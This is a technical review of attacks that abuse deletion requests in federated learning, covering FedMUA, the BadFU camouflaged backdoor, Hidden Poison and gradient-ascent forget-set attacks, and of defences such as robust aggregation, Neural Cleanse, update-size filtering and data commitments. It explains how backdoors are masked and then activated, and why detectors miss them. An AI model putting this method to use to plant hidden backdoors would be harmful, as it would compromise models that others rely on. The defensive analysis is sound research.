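The attack can succeed if the model unlearns samples with the victim's label or learns samples with a different one. Learning samples with the victim's label or unlearning samples with a different one raises the victim's score. Deleting P and Q with their features unchanged would lower the score only to 3 and leave the high rating in place. This fits Chen and colleagues' claim that unlearning the influential samples directly is ineffective, although they don't report testing it.

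The evidence favours the learning account but doesn't settle which account is right. Chen and colleagues tested FedMUA with FedEraser and KNOT, which both delete data by retraining on what remains. Neither subtracts the contribution of a sample that a client submits, so it's hard to see how either method could unlearn a sample that was never in the training data.

A comparison with randomly chosen samples suggests the opposite. When Chen and colleagues moved random samples towards the victim, the attack almost never worked on MNIST. If those samples were moved the whole way, they became copies of the victim's image, and about nine in ten had the wrong label. Training on them should have done some damage, whereas unlearning them would tend to protect the victim. The code that Chen and colleagues released could resolve the question.

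If the model unlearns the moved samples, a server could catch them by checking that everything in the forget set was part of training. If the model learns them instead, they are in the data that the client keeps, and that check would miss them.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used two malicious clients, out of 20 with FedEraser and 10 with KNOT. Their requests covered 0.3% of the data. Chen and colleagues define this fraction relative to a client's local data, so with CIFAR-10 divided equally among 20 clients, each attacker would alter seven or eight images. If they meant 0.3% of the whole training set, the total would be 150 images.

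The researchers chose 40 victims at random from the test data and measured the share that the model misclassified after the attack. The table gives averages over both unlearning methods and four aggregation rules, three of them robust. Purchase is a set of shopping records that the researchers sorted into two classes with a clustering algorithm.

| Dataset | ASR, IID data | ASR, non-IID data | Victims misclassified after ordinary unlearning, IID data | Clean accuracy before and after the attack, IID data |
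|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 91% | 70% | 7.5% | 87.7%, 87.7% |
| MNIST | 84% | 49% | 0.6% | 97.2%, 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 84% | 4.4% | 82.3%, 81.5% |

Ordinary unlearning rarely caused these errors, so the attack must have caused most of them. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

The victims can't have been a random sample of the test data. The CIFAR-10 models misclassified about 18% of test images before the attack, but only 4.4% of the victims after ordinary unlearning. Chen and colleagues presumably counted only victims that the model had classified correctly beforehand. That choice is reasonable, but they should have described it.

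The individual results are also less precise than the averages suggest. With 40 victims, a 90% success rate in one setting has a margin of error of about nine points. Success rates for 40 victims can vary in steps of 2.5 points, but every rate in the paper's tables is a multiple of five. The researchers may have tested only 20 victims or rounded the results.

The attack's success rate fell with non-IID data, by 35 points on MNIST, although Chen and colleagues call the drop slight. They suggest that the attack generalises less easily from one client to another when the clients' data differ. On Purchase, most of the drop came from KNOT, where the success rate fell from 94% to 58%, compared with a fall from 89% to about 83% for FedEraser. The KNOT models were only about 60% accurate on the non-IID Purchase data, which is poor for a task with two classes.

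The attack was less successful on the kind of data that motivates it. On real credit records with IID data, its average success rate was 55%, compared with about 80% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues say this is because numerical and categorical features are harder to manipulate than images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack reached 91% on Purchase, which also consists of records.

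#### A tighter bound

Chen and colleagues repeated the IID tests with smaller values of $\epsilon$. The table shows their results averaged over both unlearning methods and three aggregation rules.

| Distance a sample could move towards the victim | Purchase | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the way | 93% | 83% | 93% |
| 80% | 81% | 74% | 84% |
| 60% | 77% | 63% | 78% |

Restricting the changes weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Even the smallest change tested moved a sample 60% of the way to the victim's record, leaving it closer to that record than to its own original. The experiment didn't measure how well the attack would work with changes too small for a careful reader of the data to notice.

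#### More clients and more victims

FedMUA's success depends heavily on the attackers' share of the federation. With 20 clients, a single attacker succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. Four attackers reached about 80% in most cases. In a separate test with two attackers and requests covering 1% of the data, the success rate was high with 20 clients and fell as the number of clients grew. Chen and colleagues report a sharp drop at 60 clients, where the attackers make up about 3% of the federation, although the largest number of clients they list for the test is 50. A bank attacking alone in a large consortium would probably succeed much less often than the main results suggest.

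Attacking several people at once was also harder. The attacker selected influential samples for each victim and combined them into one request. Going from one victim to nine reduced the success rate by about 45% on average, which Chen and colleagues again describe as a slight decrease. FedMUA is therefore better suited to harming a few chosen people than to shifting the ratings of a large group.

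### The weak baselines, and why Hidden Poison failed

Chen and colleagues compared FedMUA with three other attacks. One moved randomly chosen samples towards the victim. The other two, Hidden Poison and MSFA, came from centralised machine learning, and the researchers applied them directly to the federation. MSFA uses optimisation to choose which samples to delete. All three had success rates near zero on MNIST and reached only about 20% on CIFAR-10.

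These comparisons show that the choice of samples matters, but they don't show how much changing the samples' features adds. To measure that, Chen and colleagues would have had to delete the influential samples without changing them first. They also didn't test changing the labels, the alternative that FedMUA's design is supposed to improve on.

Hidden Poison fails even though BadFU uses a similar scheme and works well. Both add poison and camouflage to the training data and then delete the camouflage. Chen and colleagues say Hidden Poison fails because averaging many clients' updates weakens the poison, so the attacker needs more of it.

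The amounts of data support this explanation. Lu and colleagues' attacker was one of five clients and put the trigger into 850 images, or 1.7% of CIFAR-10's training set. Chen and colleagues set malicious requests at a fraction of a percent in most of these comparisons, and only two of the 20 clients were malicious in the FedEraser test. All three baselines did better with KNOT, where two of the ten clients were malicious. Chen and colleagues attribute this to KNOT's training method, but the attackers' larger share of clients could also explain it.

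The attacks also differ in what they train the model to do. Hidden Poison targets one chosen image and uses no trigger. If that image shows a cat, the honest clients' cat pictures help the model classify it correctly, both before and after the deletion. BadFU's trigger appears only in the attacker's data, so no honest client has images that would train the model to ignore it.

Another likely reason is that Hidden Poison fits its camouflage to the gradients of one trained model, but in a federation the model changes every round. BadFU's camouflage doesn't have to match any particular version. Nobody has tested these explanations separately, for example by running both attacks in the same federation with the same amount of poison.

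### Is a changed label really easier to detect?

Chen and colleagues claim, without measuring it, that the server's "malicious unlearning request detection mechanisms" could catch changed labels. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that no defence against malicious unlearning attacks yet exists. The advantage of changing features instead of labels is therefore hypothetical, because it depends on a hypothetical detector.

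#### What the server receives

In FedMUA, the malicious client trains locally and sends the server only its updated model parameters, as every other client does, so the server cannot see either a false label or a false feature, such as income.

Parameters can still reveal something about labels. In *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested ULIA, a method that lets a curious server infer which classes a client has asked it to forget. They present it as a privacy threat, but it also bears on whether labels leave a trace in the parameters.

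ULIA compares the model parameters from before and after the deletion. The last layer of a classifier has a separate set of weights for each class, and forgetting images of one class changes that class's weights most. The method estimates the gradient of the forgotten data from the change in the client's model, $\Delta_{\text{local}}$, and the change in the global model, $\Delta_{\text{global}}$:

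$$\Delta\nabla L = \frac{\Delta_{\text{global}}-\Delta_{\text{local}}}{(1-p_k)\,\eta}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's weight in the average and $\eta$ is the estimated learning rate. The derivation assumes that only the requesting client's model changes, which gives $\Delta_{\text{global}} = p_k\,\Delta_{\text{local}}$. The formula then reduces to $-\Delta_{\text{local}}/\eta$, so all the information about the labels is in the client's own update. ULIA averages the estimated gradient for each class and picks out the classes more than two standard deviations above the mean.

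Wang and colleagues tested ULIA with ten clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored each attempt by the overlap between the inferred labels and the true ones. When the forget set had a single label and made up 10% of the client's IID data, the scores averaged between 89% and 97%, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. When it made up 1%, the scores averaged between 75% and 84%.

The results for two or three labels are more doubtful. At most one of ten numbers can be more than two standard deviations above their mean, so the published rule can't identify two or three forgotten classes out of ten, although the paper reports high scores for doing so. This problem doesn't affect the results for a single label.

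FedMUA's requests also use samples with a single label, which is the easiest case for a method like ULIA. However, the requests cover 0.3% of the data, a smaller share than any that Wang and colleagues tested. ULIA also depends on seeing each client's update, which secure aggregation would hide.

Even a perfect result would only partly support Chen and colleagues. ULIA can reveal that a client deleted samples labelled "low-risk", but not whether those X-rays really were low-risk. To detect a false label, the server would need access to the images or to other information that contradicts the label. For example, a clinic's request to delete low-risk screening images might look suspicious if the update pointed to urgent cases.

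#### Traces of changed features

Changing features can also leave traces that a server can detect by looking at individual updates. Chen and colleagues base their defence on the unusually large early updates sent by clients that had changed features.

Chen and colleagues compared the malicious clients with normal ones, not with clients that had changed labels, so their results don't show whether changed features or changed labels are easier to detect. A fair test would run both versions of the attack at the same success rate, add some honest deletion requests, and measure how often a detector could tell the malicious requests from the honest ones. The literature covered here includes no such test.

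#### Feature unlearning as cover

FedMUA's disguise also depends on what a normal feature-unlearning request looks like. Ferrari, by Gu and colleagues, is a legitimate feature-unlearning method. They tested it on three kinds of feature that a client might want to remove: private information, such as marital status or the number of pregnancies in medical records; backdoor triggers; and misleading cues, such as the colour of a handwritten digit when the model should classify it by shape.

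An honest request to forget a feature concerns the same feature in every sample. Ferrari changes only the chosen positions in each record. A FedMUA request changes each sample by a different amount, in whichever features differ from the victim's. In the two-dimensional example, moving P all the way adds 2 to its income and subtracts 1 from its savings, while moving Q all the way adds 2 to its income and doesn't change its savings. The attacker couldn't truthfully describe this as a request to forget income, savings, or both, because it replaces the customers' details with someone else's.

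Anyone who could read the altered records would have further reason for suspicion. If the samples moved all the way, the records would be identical. Even a partial move could be obvious in images, since a picture halfway between a horse and a cat looks like a double exposure. A person could also easily spot a changed label on an ordinary photograph. In a table of credit records, both changes might look plausible, because an unusual income isn't necessarily false and two similar customers can have different ratings.

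With Ferrari, however, the client does the unlearning alone and the server never sees the records. This privacy makes it easy for a malicious client to hide changed features, but it would hide changed labels just as well. Chen and colleagues didn't test FedMUA with Ferrari or any other feature-unlearning method. FedEraser and KNOT were designed to remove whole clients, and the FedMUA paper doesn't fully explain how they would handle a request to forget certain features.

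### Where true labels do help a backdoor attacker

The argument against changing labels is stronger when someone can inspect the samples in a deletion request, as is common in centralised machine learning, where the provider holds the training data. Inspection could also happen in a federation that required clients to show their forget sets to an auditor.

Song and colleagues design their removable backdoor for a provider of this kind. The attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so all the poisoned samples keep their true labels, both those in the deletion request and those that remain. This avoids the suspicion that a request to forget mislabelled samples would arouse, and it suits attackers who can't change labels.

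An attacker who keeps the labels true has to hide the whole change in the features. Song and colleagues use a trigger made mostly of smooth, gradual variations across the image, then blur the result and penalise patterns that stand out. They aim to keep the change too faint to notice, whereas FedMUA, which also changes features rather than labels, may turn one record into a copy of another.

In BadFU, only the samples in the forget set need true labels. An auditor who compared each image in the request with its label would find no errors, because the false labels are on the backdoor samples, which are not part of the request.

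| Attack | Labels in the forget set | Features in the forget set | Poisoned data that stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadFU | True | Every image has the trigger | Images with the trigger and the target label, mostly false |
| Song and colleagues' removable backdoor | True | Every image has a faint trigger | More images with a faint trigger and true labels |
| FedMUA, if the model unlearns the moved samples | Not clearly specified | Moved towards the victim's | None |
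| FedMUA, if the model learns the moved samples | Not clearly specified | The request names only the differences to remove | The moved samples |

An auditor who looked at the images could still detect BadFU, even though their labels are true. With the BadNets trigger, every picture in the request would have the same small patch, whether it showed a truck or a frog. The Blended trigger would be harder to see. The clean-deletion attacks would be harder still to detect by looking, because their forget sets can consist entirely of unaltered images with true labels.

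Each client in a federation controls its own labels, so an attacker can mislabel samples without arousing suspicion unless someone examines them. BadFU's attacker can therefore use false labels freely in the data it keeps, as long as any inspection covers only the forget set.

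## How existing defences perform

A federation's server can't examine its clients' images or labels, so defences against these attacks mostly work on the model and the updates that clients send. A deletion request changes both, so a defence applied only before the request may miss a backdoor that becomes active afterwards.

### Median and trimmed mean against BadFU

Lu and colleagues replaced the server's weighted average with the median and then with the trimmed mean, keeping one malicious client among five. The table compares the results with those for the weighted average. All the tests used the BadNets trigger.

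| Dataset | Aggregation rule | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain averaging | 24.08% | 96.95% (retraining), 90.36% (FedEraser) |
| MNIST | Median | 1.14% | 84.04% |
| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 1.42% | 94.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 21.55% | 99.32% (retraining), 90.76% (FedEraser) |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 6.55% | 96.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 7.16% | 76.97% |

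Neither the trimmed mean nor the median stopped the attack. The trimmed mean did better on CIFAR-10 and the median did better on MNIST, so neither is clearly safer. Lu and colleagues don't state which unlearning method they used in this test, so it is hard to judge how much the two rules helped. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean lowered the attack success rate by 22 points if they retrained and by 14 if they used FedEraser. The median lowered it by 3 points if they retrained and raised it by 6 if they used FedEraser.

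Both rules lowered the attack success rate before the deletion, but this helps the attacker because it makes the backdoor harder to detect. Under the median on MNIST, even a tester who knew the trigger would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

#### Why a filter misses a masked backdoor

Camouflage samples leave a training-time filter with little to remove because they cancel most of the backdoor samples' effect on the client's update. Suppose that in one round the backdoor samples would raise a parameter linking the trigger to the target label by 0.30, and the camouflage samples would lower it by 0.27. The client sends the sum, a rise of 0.03, which could easily pass for an honest update. After the client deletes the camouflage samples, the same backdoor samples raise the parameter by the full 0.30.

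A filter can limit that larger push only if it still runs during the unlearning rounds. With full retraining, the server discards the model that the filter protected and restarts from the initial parameters, so nothing the filter achieved in the first training run carries over.

Lu and colleagues describe the two rules as training-stage defences but don't make clear whether the server also used them in the unlearning rounds. If the server went back to plain averaging, a high ASR was to be expected, and the test shows only that filtering the first training run isn't enough. If it kept using the rules, the result is more worrying, because retraining without the camouflage amounts to an ordinary backdoor attack, and both rules would have failed to stop a single client from carrying it out. Testing an ordinary backdoor attack under the same rules, with no unlearning, would help to distinguish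 these cases, but they don't report one.

The second possibility is plausible, because the median protects a model well only when honest clients roughly agree. Suppose four honest clients return 0.52, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57 for a parameter, and an attacker returns 0.90. This raises the average from 0.545 to 0.616 but the median only from 0.545 to 0.55. With non-IID data, the honest values might be 0.30, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.78, which have the same average. The attacker's 0.90 would then raise the median from 0.55 to 0.65, slightly more than it raises the average.

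### FedMUA under the same rules

Chen and colleagues tested FedMUA, the attack that makes the model misclassify a chosen person, under the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Averaging their results for FedEraser and KNOT gives these success rates:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, IID | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| MNIST, IID | 87.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 85% |
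| CIFAR-10, IID | 95% | 87.5% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Purchase, non-IID | 70% | 72.5% | 70% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 90% | 77.5% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Credit records, IID | 52.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 77.5% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% |

The median produced the largest improvement in the table, 12.5 points on non-IID CIFAR-10. On the credit records, the median and the trimmed mean both did slightly worse than plain averaging. With only 40 victims per setting, most of these differences could be due to chance.

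Krum performed surprisingly poorly against FedMUA, which still succeeded against 80% to 95% of victims on the three main datasets with IID data, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method. Chen and colleagues report that malicious clients send unusually large updates in the early rounds, when Krum should rarely choose them because it keeps only the most typical update. The malicious models may have become less unusual in later rounds, or the server may not have applied Krum in the rounds that mattered. It is unclear from the paper which happened, so its Krum results are weak evidence about a server that uses the rule throughout unlearning.

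### Neural Cleanse on the finished model

Lu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which searches each class for signs of a planted trigger, on three ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 in a simulated federation. One model was clean, one had an ordinary backdoor, and one had BadFU's masked backdoor before any deletion. The attacker's target was class 0. Neural Cleanse marks a class as suspicious if its index is below −2.

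| Model | Index for class 0 | Lowest index for any class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.53 | −2.24 (class 6) |
| Ordinary backdoor | −0.71 | −1.39 (class 6) |
| BadFU before deletion | −0.12 | −1.33 (class 1) |

Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors and flagged only one class, which was in the clean model. The target class did not have the lowest index in either backdoored model.

Neural Cleanse missed both the ordinary backdoor and BadFU, so the test can't show whether camouflage hides a backdoor from this detector. The detector didn't work on this federation's models even when the backdoor wasn't camouflaged. Lu and colleagues also found that its anomaly index changed from one repetition to the next. They suggest that federated models fit their training data less tightly than centralised ones, which leaves a fainter trace of the trigger.

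Chance alone could explain the false alarm. If the indices of a clean model were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling below −2. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21% with ten classes and about 90% with a hundred. The real indices aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but scanning the model after every deletion would probably produce some false alarms.

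Lu and colleagues don't report scanning the model after unlearning, when BadFU's backdoor is active. The ordinary backdoor hints at what such a scan might find, because a BadFU model retrained without its camouflage has also learned from clean images and backdoor samples. Neural Cleanse gave the ordinary backdoor's target class an index of −0.71, so it might well have missed the activated backdoor too. This is a guess from one model and an unstable index, and the paper doesn't give the ordinary backdoor's ASR. Someone still needs to run the scan several times after unlearning, with clean and openly backdoored models for comparison.

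### Fine-pruning and STRIP after activation

Few studies have tested a defence on an activated backdoor. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao and colleagues tested two defences before and after unlearning, in centralised training. Like BadFU, their attack uses camouflage, but all its samples keep their true labels. One neural network generates a faint trigger tailored to each image, and another generates the camouflage. On CIFAR-10 with first-order unlearning, the ASR rose from 12.67% to 87.87% after the provider deleted 250 camouflage images.

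Fine-pruning removes neurons that ordinary images barely activate, starting with the least active, because a backdoor may depend on neurons that the model otherwise seldom uses. Before unlearning, the ASR stayed low throughout pruning, so the defence had little to remove. After unlearning, the ASR stayed high until Zhao and colleagues had pruned many neurons, and by then clean accuracy had also fallen substantially. This suggests that the backdoor relied on many of the same neurons as ordinary classification.

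The original fine-pruning method prunes the model and then trains it further, but Zhao and colleagues describe only the pruning. This omission matters in a federation because honest clients could easily supply the extra training.

STRIP examines individual inputs instead of the model. It blends each input with several clean images and measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions as entropy. If a clean picture of a cat is blended with a truck, the model might assign 50% probability to each class, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the picture carries a strong trigger, the model may still assign 99% probability to the target class, which gives an entropy of about 0.08 bits. STRIP therefore flags inputs with unusually low entropy.

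That warning didn't appear in these tests. Before unlearning, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped heavily on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After unlearning, they still overlapped on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-10 the triggered inputs had higher entropy than before. Blending probably disrupts a faint trigger made for one image.

STRIP could do better against BadFU than it did here, because a fixed patch in the corner, like BadFU's BadNets trigger, might survive blending much better. Lu and colleagues didn't test STRIP against BadFU. In a federation, STRIP would also have to run wherever the model is used, since each hospital classifies its own X-rays and the server never sees them. Neither STRIP nor fine-pruning is aimed at FedMUA, which has no trigger.

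### Scaling down large updates

Chen and colleagues designed a defence specifically against malicious unlearning. They measured the total size of each client's gradients in every round and found that the two malicious clients generally sent larger updates than the others in the first rounds. FedEraser and KNOT both unlearn by retraining, so these are presumably the first unlearning rounds. The server flags updates whose size is above the upper quartile and multiplies them by a constant $\lambda$ before combining them with the rest. With $\lambda = 1$ the defence does nothing, and smaller values reduce the flagged clients' influence.

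With $\lambda = 0.1$, the defence reduced FedMUA's average success rate from 91% to 35% on Purchase, from 84% to 15% on MNIST and from 93% to 58% on CIFAR-10. This is the best measured result against any of the federated attacks, and the method requires little computation. Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's continued success on CIFAR-10 to the dataset's complexity. Another possible reason is that the malicious updates stand out only at first, so later ones may pass the filter.

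#### How many honest clients it flags

By definition, about a quarter of values lie above the upper quartile, so a server with 20 clients would flag about five in every round, even if none were malicious.

Suppose 18 honest clients send updates with sizes 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.7, and two malicious clients send updates with sizes 3.6 and 4.0. The upper quartile is 2.45, so the server flags both malicious clients and the three honest ones at 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. If all clients start with equal weight, the malicious clients' combined share falls from 10% to about 1.3% after the server reduces the flagged clients' weights and rescales all weights to add up to one. Each of the three flagged honest clients loses as much influence as each malicious client.

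Chen and colleagues call their rule the interquartile range (IQR) method, but that name usually refers to a stricter test, which flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. In the example, the lower quartile is 1.45 and the upper quartile is 2.45, so the interquartile range is 1.0 and the threshold is 2.45 + 1.5 = 3.95. The stricter test would flag no honest clients, but it would also miss the malicious update of 3.6. The paper's description supports the looser rule, and the results may depend heavily on which one the researchers ran.

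The tests also suited a rule that flags a quarter of the clients. In the KNOT tests, two of the ten clients were malicious, and the rule would flag two or three. In the FedEraser tests, ten of the 20 clients took part in each round, so the rule would again flag two or three, and at most two of the participants could be malicious. In a federation with one attacker among 50 clients, the rule would flag about a dozen honest clients for every attacker it caught.

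#### What the tests leave out

Chen and colleagues tested the defence only with IID data, where honest clients send fairly similar updates. With non-IID data, the largest updates might come from a hospital with unusual patients. Scaling down that hospital's updates every round would make the shared model worse for those patients in particular, though overall accuracy might barely drop.

An honest deletion request might also produce a large update. If the client carries out the deletion itself, as in FedU, multiplying its update by 0.1 would apply only a small part of the deletion. The model could then retain data that a patient had asked the hospital to remove. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often the filter flags honest clients that are deleting data.

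They also do not report testing the filter against an attacker who knows about it. The 35%, 15% and 58% figures therefore come from attackers who did not try to keep their updates small, and the defence could be considerably weaker against one who did.

Nobody has reported testing this filter against BadFU. The BadFU attacker doesn't deliberately inflate its updates, but its backdoor samples might still make the early updates larger than usual. The published results don't show whether they do.

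### Adversarial training and anomaly detection

Chen and colleagues compared their filter with two existing methods, FAT and FADngs. In federated adversarial training (FAT), clients train on deliberately altered samples so that small changes to an input are less likely to change the model's answer. The researchers reasoned that FedMUA's moved samples are a kind of adversarial data. Even when 90% of the training samples were adversarial, the attack's average success rate was 65%, compared with about 89% without a defence.

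FAT probably addresses the wrong problem. It prepares the model for inputs altered at the time of use, but in FedMUA the victim's record is unaltered and the attacker has changed the training data around it. Making the model's predictions more stable near its training samples doesn't undo the attacker's changes to those samples.

FADngs is a federated anomaly detection method in which clients learn representations that separate unusual data more clearly from normal data, and share estimates of how densely normal data occupies each region. It reduced FedMUA's success rate by an average of 20%. About 69% of the attacks still succeeded if that means 20 percentage points, or about 71% if it means a fifth of the original rate.

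Chen and colleagues conclude that FADngs works better than FAT, but the figures in their text don't clearly support this. FAT's 65% is for its strongest setting, while the FADngs figure appears to average over several settings. The filter did better than either, with an average attack success rate of 36% over the three datasets at $\lambda = 0.1$. A full comparison would also need each defence's effect on clean accuracy, since a defence that blocks attacks by damaging the model isn't much use.

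### Looking at the direction of updates

*Malicious Forgetting*, which introduced the Fusion backdoor, also proposes a detector that looks for "directional subspace deviations" caused by coordinated backdoor updates. The abstract doesn't explain the calculation, but the idea may be that honest updates vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which together form a subspace. An update in a different direction would deviate from that subspace even if its size were normal.

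Suppose a model has three parameters and honest updates hardly change the third. Two honest updates might be (0.4, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, −0.4, 0), each with length 0.5. A malicious update of (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) has length 0.51, so a filter on size would be unlikely to flag it. But its third component, which lies outside the honest subspace, is 0.4, or 78% of its length. If several malicious clients merge the same prepared subnetwork into the model, their updates should deviate in similar directions, which would make them easier to distinguish from the effect of one client's unusual data.

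This approach would suit the Fusion backdoor, whose attackers work together and change a compact part of the network. It might work less well against BadFU, which uses a single client and so involves no coordination to detect. An honest deletion could also push the model in an unusual direction and be mistaken for an attack.

The abstract reports "high attack detection accuracy" but gives no figure for it or for the false alarm rate, which matters just as much. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests are malicious, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. The abstract also doesn't mention attackers who know about the detector.

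A detector that compares the directions of clients' updates needs access to each individual update, so it would not work under secure aggregation, and neither would the filter on update size.

### Resisting malicious requests and repairing the model

*Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a survey, describes two other recent defences against malicious unlearning or its consequences. robustFU generates "conflict samples" and changes the weights of clients' updates to resist adversarial unlearning requests. It also aims to keep the model fair to the remaining clients. Like the size filter, it limits a client's influence without rejecting its request outright. With FAST, the server identifies malicious devices, removes their influence and quickly returns the model to a safe state.

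FAUN, a recovery method from Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested STRIP), is used after the server has identified the malicious clients. It needs only a short window of those clients' updates. The server uses a proxy dataset, which stands in for the clients' own data, to compute corrective updates that remove the malicious directions. It applies these updates, and honest clients then fine-tune the model. On three datasets, FAUN reduced attack success rates to near zero and restored the model about as well as retraining, in far fewer rounds.

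That is a strong result, but the abstract describes recovery from poisoning by known attackers and does not mention backdoors activated by deletion. With BadFU, identifying the attacker is the hard part. Once the server knows which client is responsible, it can remove the backdoor by retraining without that client.

The short window of saved updates could also be a problem. If it covers only rounds before the deletion request, the camouflage will have largely cancelled the backdoor in the attacker's updates, and the malicious direction that FAUN needs to find might be faint. That direction should be clearer in updates from the unlearning rounds. A useful test would run FAUN twice on an activated BadFU model, once with updates from before the deletion and once with updates from after it.

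## Checking deletion requests before and after they are carried out

A federation can check who wants a deletion, what data the request covers and how the model behaves afterwards. In *Does 'federated unlearning' in AI improve data privacy*, Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026) argue for checks at every stage because removing data changes a model's behaviour, sometimes unpredictably. They want federations to treat unlearning as a security-sensitive operation. They recommend validating where requests come from, tracking how the model changes, looking for repeated or suspicious requests, and designing methods that remove harmful influence completely.

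Their article presents an argument but no experiments. In its main scenario, unlike in BadFU, the attacker poisons the model and then requests deletion, and an imperfect unlearning method removes the visible traces but leaves the harmful effect. Complete removal would solve that problem, but it strengthens BadFU's backdoor. The other three safeguards apply to both scenarios.

### Did the client train on this data?

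The first check is whether the data in the request was ever part of training. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed what can happen without this check when a company hosts a model but doesn't hold the training data, which is close to the position of a federated server. A user who had contributed photographs of aeroplanes asked the company to delete versions of them that had been altered in ways people couldn't easily see. The alterations moved the images towards the boundary where the model switches to another class.

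Before the deletion, the model recognised 87.8% of aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test images. Deleting 400 unaltered images lowered this to 81.7%, and deleting 400 altered ones lowered it to about 29.5%.

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that designed UBA-Inf, did more damage with fewer images. They unlearned by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set. In the strongest version of the attack, a forget set of ten altered images cut test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 80 percentage points on average.

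Both attacks need an unlearning method that works directly on the submitted samples. Retraining from scratch uses only the remaining data, so a request to delete an image that was never in the training set would have no effect.

#### Why similarity filters fail

A server could compare each submitted image with a record of the training data and reject any image that is too far from every stored one. It can't require an exact match if honest users may send a compressed copy of the original. Huang and colleagues tested six measures of distance: four kinds of image hash (a short code that changes only slightly when the image does), a learned measure of visual similarity called LPIPS, and the difference between pixels. For the honest requests, they saved the original images as JPEG files at various quality levels.

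Each filter's AUROC is the probability that it rates a random malicious image as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker could change the images freely, most filters scored above 0.7, and LPIPS was among the best. When the attacker kept the changes small, the malicious images were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were, so most scores fell well below 0.5, and LPIPS was the worst.

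Huang and colleagues also considered ignoring the submitted image and deleting its closest match in the stored training data. This keeps altered images out of the unlearning process, but an attacker can still choose which genuine images to delete. The researchers drew 3,000 random sets of ten training images to delete. Deleting an ordinary set left the model with 3.8% error on the remaining data, while deleting the worst set raised the error to 30.9%.

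Another option is membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given sample. Hu and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation, is often inaccurate and is least effective on models that generalise well. They didn't test it, or any other defence, against their attack.

#### Committing to the training data

A federation can avoid judging similarity if each client commits to its dataset before training begins. The client combines each image with a secret random number and computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. It sends the server all the hashes, or a single hash that summarises them. The server learns nothing useful about the images, but the client can't later swap one for another without being detected.

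To delete 50 X-rays, Hospital A would then name 50 entries in its committed list. *zkUnlearner* (2025) lets a data owner identify items this way, by a private index. This suits federated learning because the hospital doesn't have to send the images again, so a compressed copy can't cause the false rejections that Hu and colleagues warn about. The secret numbers address their other objection, that stored hashes could reveal who is in the dataset. Without these numbers, anyone who could guess a customer's credit record could hash the guess and look for a match.

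A commitment proves that the client fixed its data in advance, but not that it trained on that data. To prove that, the client also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) combines hashes of the training data, the deleted data and the model with compact proofs that the training and unlearning steps were correct. Such proofs usually take far more computation than the training itself, so they are very hard to use for large neural networks.

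Researchers designed most of these tools to catch a different kind of cheating. In the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), the dishonest party is the provider, who claims to have deleted data but hasn't. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) similarly proposes proofs that the other clients computed their unlearning updates correctly. It also proposes a shared ledger of signed requests, settings and hashes of model updates, which would help an investigator trace a backdoor to a particular deletion. But a BadFU request would pass all of these checks, because everything in it is genuine.

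Commitments would do more against FedMUA. They would expose altered samples in a forget set. But if the client trains on those samples after the deletion, the server would need proof that the client is now training on the original list minus the named entries, with nothing added or changed. Using commitments for this proof is an inference, and no published test of it has been found. Requiring the proof would also rule out feature unlearning, unless the federation had a separate way to verify that the client removed the same feature from every record.

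### Looking at the forget set

Lu and colleagues suggest that the server compare the data in a deletion request with the distribution of benign training data, and reject or clean up the request if it looks suspicious. They haven't tested this. The check could work well against BadFU, because every camouflage sample contains the trigger.

Even a faint trigger could become visible in an average over many images. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and at a certain pixel ordinary images average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The attacker blends in a white pattern at 10% strength, so each value $x$ becomes $0.9x + 0.1$. The average rises to 0.55. In a single image, that shift is lost in the normal variation. Over 850 images, the uncertainty in the average is only

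$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{\sqrt{850}} \approx 0.008$$

so the shift of 0.05 is more than six times the uncertainty. A BadNets patch would be easier still to find.

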